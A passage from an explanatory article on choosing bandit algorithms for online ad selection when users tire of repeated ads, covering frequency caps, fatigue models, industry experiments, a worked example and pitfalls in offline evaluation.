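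Occasional random showings can expose the mistake, because some will come after longer rests. Li and colleagues recommend giving every arm a minimum probability of being chosen, though their aim is to measure how well each arm works. In a simulation with 15 people and 90 decisions each, their algorithms without this minimum collected too little data for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between arms. Adding the minimum raised the chance above 90% and increased regret only moderately.

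## How should one choose an algorithm for a real campaign?

A fatigue model is worth building only if the site loses many clicks because of how people react to repeated ads, and has the data to learn that reaction. Otherwise, a standard algorithm with a limit on repetition may do nearly as well. Companies have deployed both kinds of system, and their tests give some idea of how much the choice matters.

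### Systems that count past showings

*Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* reports a week-long live test on campaigns for three mobile games. The existing system was a contextual form of Thompson sampling that predicted clicks from the device, the app and the hour. The new version added the fatigue score described earlier, based on what each person had seen in the past 24 hours. The researchers split users among the new version, the old version and a random choice of creative, with about 1.1 million showings for each.

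Compared with random choice, the old version raised the click rate by 4% and the new one by 8%. Conversions (such as logging back in to the game) per showing rose by 4% with the old version and 9% with the new one. The difference between the versions is statistically clear for conversions (p < 0.01) but not for clicks (p < 0.1). In one campaign the old version did 5% worse than random choice on clicks and the new one did 21% better, but this campaign had the least data. The new version still picked whichever creative had the highest predicted click rate at that moment, so it responded to fatigue without planning ahead.

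Yahoo made a similar change to a much larger system (Aharon, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019, *Soft Frequency Capping for Improved Ad Click Prediction in Yahoo Gemini Native*). An auction ranked ads by the advertiser's bid times the predicted click probability. The prediction didn't account for how often the person had seen the ad, so Yahoo also had hard caps. By default, a person could see ads from one campaign at most five times a week, and a single ad at most twice a day.

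A soft cap lowers an ad's predicted click rate instead of removing the ad. The prediction becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+w_f)}}$$

where $s$ is the ad's score without fatigue and $w_f$ is a learned weight for people who have seen the campaign $f$ times in the past week. With a weight of −0.5, a prediction of 5% drops to 3.1%. At equal bids, this ad would still beat a fresh one at 2%, whereas a hard cap might have removed it from the auction.

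Adding soft caps to the hard ones raised revenue per thousand showings by 3.5%, while replacing the hard caps with soft ones raised it by 7.3%, about twice as much. The reported results cover only several days, so they don't show whether people who saw more repeats went on to use Yahoo less.

Yahoo got the best predictions from one fatigue curve for all campaigns, because each campaign had too little data for its own curve. But fatigue seemed to differ between groups of people. After five views of a campaign, click rates had fallen almost twice as much for people in their fifties as for people in their twenties.

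Duolingo, a language-learning app, applies the same idea to its practice reminders. Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* reports that data on about 200 million reminders confirmed a novelty effect, in which a message persuades best when it is new to the learner. Duolingo's bandit algorithm therefore lowers the score of messages the learner has received recently. The penalty fades over time, following the same forgetting curve the company uses for vocabulary.

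According to the newsletter Normcore Tech, the new algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and retention of new users by over 2%. The control group got messages picked at random, so these figures combine the benefit of better messages with the benefit of spacing messages out.

### Systems that leave repetition out

A plain stochastic algorithm can suit a short test in which few people see anything twice. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used Thompson sampling to test 50 versions of a promotional email at Meta. They split 5.1 million recipients into three batches and sent each version to an equal share of the first batch. The best version refined by AI had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best version written by people.

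Because each batch went to different people, fatigue could hardly build up during the test. In a simulation based on the results, with 40 versions and 100,000 emails, Thompson sampling lost about 65% fewer opens than sending each version equally often. Both methods reliably found a version that beat the best human-written one.

Pinterest's system, which Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PinDCO*, chooses among versions of an ad by predicting which one the user is most likely to click. It shows that version except on a small share of page views, when it picks one of the others at random. The prediction is based on the user's interests, the context and each version's past results, but the paper doesn't mention counting how often the user has seen each version.

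Pinterest's full system raised the click rate on ads across the platform by 3.09%. Two simpler systems raised it by 1.49% and 1.70%, but they also reduced the number of sessions in which people clicked, saved or otherwise engaged with any content, by 0.24% and 0.12%. Someone tracking only ad clicks would have missed this loss. The full system avoided it, partly by penalizing tall images that push other content down the page.

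At Amazon, Fiez and colleagues ran dozens of live experiments in which Thompson sampling and a form of successive elimination each got half of the traffic. In one, Thompson sampling eventually gave nearly all its traffic to a message that the elimination method had dropped after two weeks. This was another case of Simpson's paradox, because response to all the messages had improved while Thompson sampling was shifting traffic to that one.

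The elimination method relies on Amazon's observation that the differences between messages' response rates were steadier than the rates themselves. It compares messages by estimating how much each would have earned if it had received all the traffic. In simulations based on a past experiment, its regret was almost as low as Thompson sampling's, and it identified the best message sooner than any other method tested. The more cautious algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had nearly twice the regret by the time it finished.

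Equal shares can beat Thompson sampling when rates change. In *AExGym* (2024), Thompson sampling did 1.8% worse than equal shares on data from one field experiment, while a contextual algorithm did 0.5% better.

### What caps and rotation gain and lose

A frequency cap limits how far an algorithm's own choices can move click rates. Suppose ad A's click rate starts at 5%, drops by a fifth each time a person sees it, and recovers after a week, while ad B's is always 3.5%. Without a cap, A's rate falls to 3.2% at the third showing, below B's. With a cap of two showings per person per week, A's rate is 5% and then 4%, both above B's. Its average stays between 4.5% and 5% whatever the algorithm does, which is stable enough for UCB1 or Thompson sampling to rank the two ads correctly.

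More generally, the ranking is safe if the best ad's click rate at the last showing the cap allows is still higher than the other ads' rates when people are fresh to them. This assumes that the ads don't affect each other's click rates and that the cap's time window is at least as long as people need to recover.

A cap that is too tight loses clicks. If B's click rate is only 2%, someone who visits five times a week would click 0.168 times on average if shown A every time, but only 0.15 times with the cap, a loss of about 11%. Caps also don't control timing, since two showings use up a weekly cap of two whether they are a minute or six days apart. Darmasubramanian and colleagues criticize both caps and even spacing as simple heuristics that don't account for people's long-term interest.

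More variety doesn't necessarily lead people to click or send messages more. *PCap* (2026) describes a Facebook Marketplace test of a uniform cap on listings from the same category. Views of listings rose by 0.31%, but neither clicks on them nor messages about them increased significantly. The test limited similar listings, not repeats of one ad, so it is only indirect evidence about frequency caps.

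Creative rotation shows several ads in a fixed order or in fixed shares. Each person's exposure to each ad then stays about the same from week to week, and so do the click rates, apart from outside changes. But weaker ads keep their share of the traffic. If nobody tires of any of the ads, an equal rotation of ads with click rates of 5%, 4% and 3% loses 10,000 clicks per million page views compared with showing only the best ad.

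A site can also treat whole rotations as arms. It might show some people only A and others A and B in turn, and let a stochastic algorithm choose between the two rotations for new people. The click rates the algorithm compares then reflect the fatigue each rotation causes. But each assignment has to last long enough for people to react, so the algorithm learns slowly.

Rotating creatives doesn't help when people are tired of the advertiser. In that case, Amazon Ads' guide *Ad fatigue* recommends frequency caps, a wider audience or a break from advertising, but this is advice from a company that sells ads, not experimental evidence.

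### How to test for a reaction

A falling click rate doesn't prove that people are tired of an ad. Shaw (2025), in *Creative Fatigue Screening with Path Signatures*, tested a warning system on 264 simulated daily click records, 72 of which contained a fatigue-like drop. The system caught 68 of those drops but also raised an alarm in 60 of the other 192 records. When only the mix of people seeing the ad had changed, it raised a false alarm 96% of the time, and the other methods did about as badly.

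The site therefore has to randomize exposure. It can do so in five steps:

1. On a small share of traffic, randomly assign each person a number of showings of ad A over a set period. Fill the remaining slots with an unrelated ad.
2. Show A to people from every group on a later visit, and test whether their click rate depends on how often they saw it before. Also compare how many people in each group came back, because the most annoyed may have left.
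3. On that same visit, show B instead of A to a random half of each group, to find out whether the fatigue has spread beyond A.
4. Compare the size of the effect with the gap between the ads and the length of the campaign.
5. Check whether the site can record what each person has seen, both in the test and in the main campaign.

For the fourth step, let $\Delta$ be A's lead over B when people are fresh, and let $D$ be the fall in A's click rate if the site always shows A. Suppose A never improves with repetition and B's click rate is constant. Then no schedule can beat the better of "always A" and "always B" by more than

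$$\min(D,\Delta)\times T$$

clicks over $T$ page views. This is because no page view can do better than A's fresh rate. "Always A" falls short of that rate by at most $D$ per page view, and "always B" by $\Delta$. If $D$ is 0.1 percentage points, a perfect schedule gains at most 100 clicks in a campaign of 100,000 page views, which would hardly justify a fatigue model. At 100 million page views, the limit is 100,000 clicks.

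The fifth step can rule out an otherwise suitable algorithm. In a live ad test in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), people who had opted out of tracking had no identifier that lasted from one request to the next. Without one, a site can't count or limit how many times it shows each person an ad. Privacy rules can also restrict the use of data on individuals, a problem that *Reach Measurement, Optimization and Frequency Capping In Targeted Online Advertising Under k-Anonymity* (2025) addresses.

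Incomplete records can also make fatigue look weaker than it is. At Yahoo, 70% of showings to users of unknown gender, many of whom were probably not registered, counted as first views of a campaign, compared with about 40% for other users. The unknown users also seemed to tire of ads much less. Aharon and colleagues suggest that these users had a different experience of the site, but missed showings would have a similar effect, because repeat views recorded as first views lower the click rate for first views.

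### Matching the results to an algorithm

| What the tests find | Suitable algorithm | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Past showings matter little, or a cap keeps their effect small | Stochastic, such as Thompson sampling | The reaction builds up after the test ends |
| Past showings matter, the site records them, and most people have few visits left | Contextual, with the exposure count as context | It ignores how this showing affects later visits |
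| Click rates rise and fall, but the gaps between ads stay about the same | Best-of-both-worlds, such as Tsallis-INF | The winning ad may lower the response to every ad |
| The ranking changes, but the site can't predict the changes or count showings per person | Tracking, with a window or a change detector | It switches too late and can't plan a rest |
| Repetition reverses the ranking, people return often, and the site records what they see | Fatigue model with planning | The model has the wrong recovery time or the wrong form of reaction |

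If people are tired of all ads, changing how many they see may help more than choosing better ones. *Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes using reinforcement learning to decide when to send push notifications on Twitter. In a production experiment, more users stayed with the service as a result. An advertising site could likewise include "no ad" among its options and count return visits as part of the reward.

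*Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) models arms whose rewards drop when the algorithm uses them and recover with rest. The model doesn't require a particular recovery curve, which reduces the risk of assuming the wrong one, but it still treats each ad's fatigue separately.

A site that can't run the tests could start with a moderate cap and a stochastic algorithm. Yahoo raised revenue by 3.6% by removing its hard caps once soft caps were in place, so even there the hard caps were not very expensive.

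### A worked case

Suppose a news site has two million logged-in readers, each of whom will visit 40 times during an eight-week campaign. It tests two ads, A and B, on a tenth of these readers, split into five equal groups. In their first four visits, the groups see A zero, one, two, three and four times respectively, and an unrelated ad the rest of the time. On the fifth visit, half of each group sees A and half sees B, so each click rate in the table is based on 20,000 readers.

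| Showings of A in the first four visits | A's click rate on the fifth visit | B's click rate on the fifth visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 3.9% |

A's fall of 1.6 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. B's fall of 0.1 points is only half its standard error. The reaction therefore seems specific to A, although the test can't rule out a small effect on B. Suppose a follow-up test shows that A recovers fully after a customer makes four visits without seeing it, and that people don't tire of B.

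A's fall is larger than its initial lead of one point, so repetition reverses the ranking. By the formula, the gain is at most one point per page view, or 800,000 clicks over 80 million page views. Readers also come back often, and the site records what they see. These conditions match the last row of the table of algorithms, but a cap might make the first row suitable too. To compare the options, we can treat A's click rate as depending only on the reader's last four visits, fix B's at 4%, and ignore the clicks lost while learning.

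| Method | What it leads to | Click rate | Clicks in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A every time | 3.40% | 2,720,000 |
| Stochastic algorithm without a cap | A until its average falls to 4%, then mostly B | about 4.00% | about 3,200,000 |
| Contextual algorithm without planning | A three times, B twice, repeated | 4.12% | 3,296,000 |
| Stochastic algorithm with a cap of two showings of A in any five visits | A twice, B three times, repeated | 4.24% | 3,392,000 |
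| Fatigue model with planning | A twice, B four times, repeated | 4.27% | 3,413,000 |

Without a cap, the stochastic algorithm keeps showing A until it has lost all of A's early lead, like the averaging rule described earlier. The contextual algorithm uses A's current click rate, but it shows A whenever that rate is above 4%, so the rate never fully recovers. With the cap, A's click rate never falls below 4.6%, and Thompson sampling correctly favors A whenever the cap allows.

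The cap achieves about 90% of the planned schedule's gain over always showing B. The fatigue model could add 21,000 clicks, or 0.6%, but would lose that advantage if its estimate of how quickly A recovers were wrong. The site should therefore start with Thompson sampling and the cap. The exact cap matters little, since a cap of one would give 4.20% and a cap of three 4.12%. If the site had many ads that wore out at different speeds, a single cap would fit them less well and a model would help more.

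### Evaluating the choice

Replay is a common way to test an algorithm on old data. The site runs the new algorithm on a log of page views for which ads were chosen at random. When the algorithm picks the same ad as the one in the log, the site counts the recorded response. Otherwise, it discards the page view. This is much cheaper than a live test, and it works if people's responses don't depend on what they saw before.

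In the worked case, replay would select the wrong ad. If the log comes from a random choice between A and B at each visit, readers have seen A twice in their last four visits on average, so A's click rate in the log is 4.2%. Replay would predict 4.2% for "always A" and 4% for "always B", but "always A" would get only 3.4% in a live campaign.

Amazon's elimination method has the same weakness, because its estimates also come from people who saw each message only part of the time. In this case, it would drop B and give all the traffic to A, and A's click rate would then fall.

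Replay would be valid here if the site kept only page views where the current ad and the reader's last four ads all matched the new algorithm's choices. With a random log, that leaves one page view in 32 if there are two ads to choose from, and one in 100,000 if there are ten. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* tested its algorithm live for this reason, although the old system had been tuned with replay.

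Logs from a deployed algorithm can also mislead because they contain only the ads it selected. Yahoo's click rate fell steadily with repetition but jumped slightly at 25 previous views. Aharon and colleagues attribute the jump to their model, which used a single weight for 25 or more views and so underestimated clicks at exactly 25. An ad needed an unusually high score to win the auction despite that low prediction, so the winning ads were clicked more often than the model predicted.

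Lee and colleagues avoided a similar problem in two further campaigns by comparing versions only on the first batch, before Thompson sampling changed each version's share.

A live test should assign each person, rather than each page view, to an algorithm. If the same person sees ads chosen by both algorithms, fatigue caused by one also lowers the click rate under the other, which can hide the difference between them. The test in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* kept each person with a lasting identifier in the same group, but it had to randomize each request separately for people who had opted out of tracking.

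Both that test and the fatigue-aware one lasted a week, which is too short to measure slow fatigue. If the reaction follows the exponential curve used earlier, with $\tau$ = 60 days, it reaches only 11% of its eventual size after a week and about 64% after two months. A site can keep measuring the effect for longer by launching the new system for most people and keeping a small random group on the old one.

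*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a two-month experiment of this kind with filters for outdated content. The filters increased positive engagement by 0.26% (±0.18 percentage points). Two months would have been too short at Pandora, where the reaction to extra ads took more than a year to stabilize.
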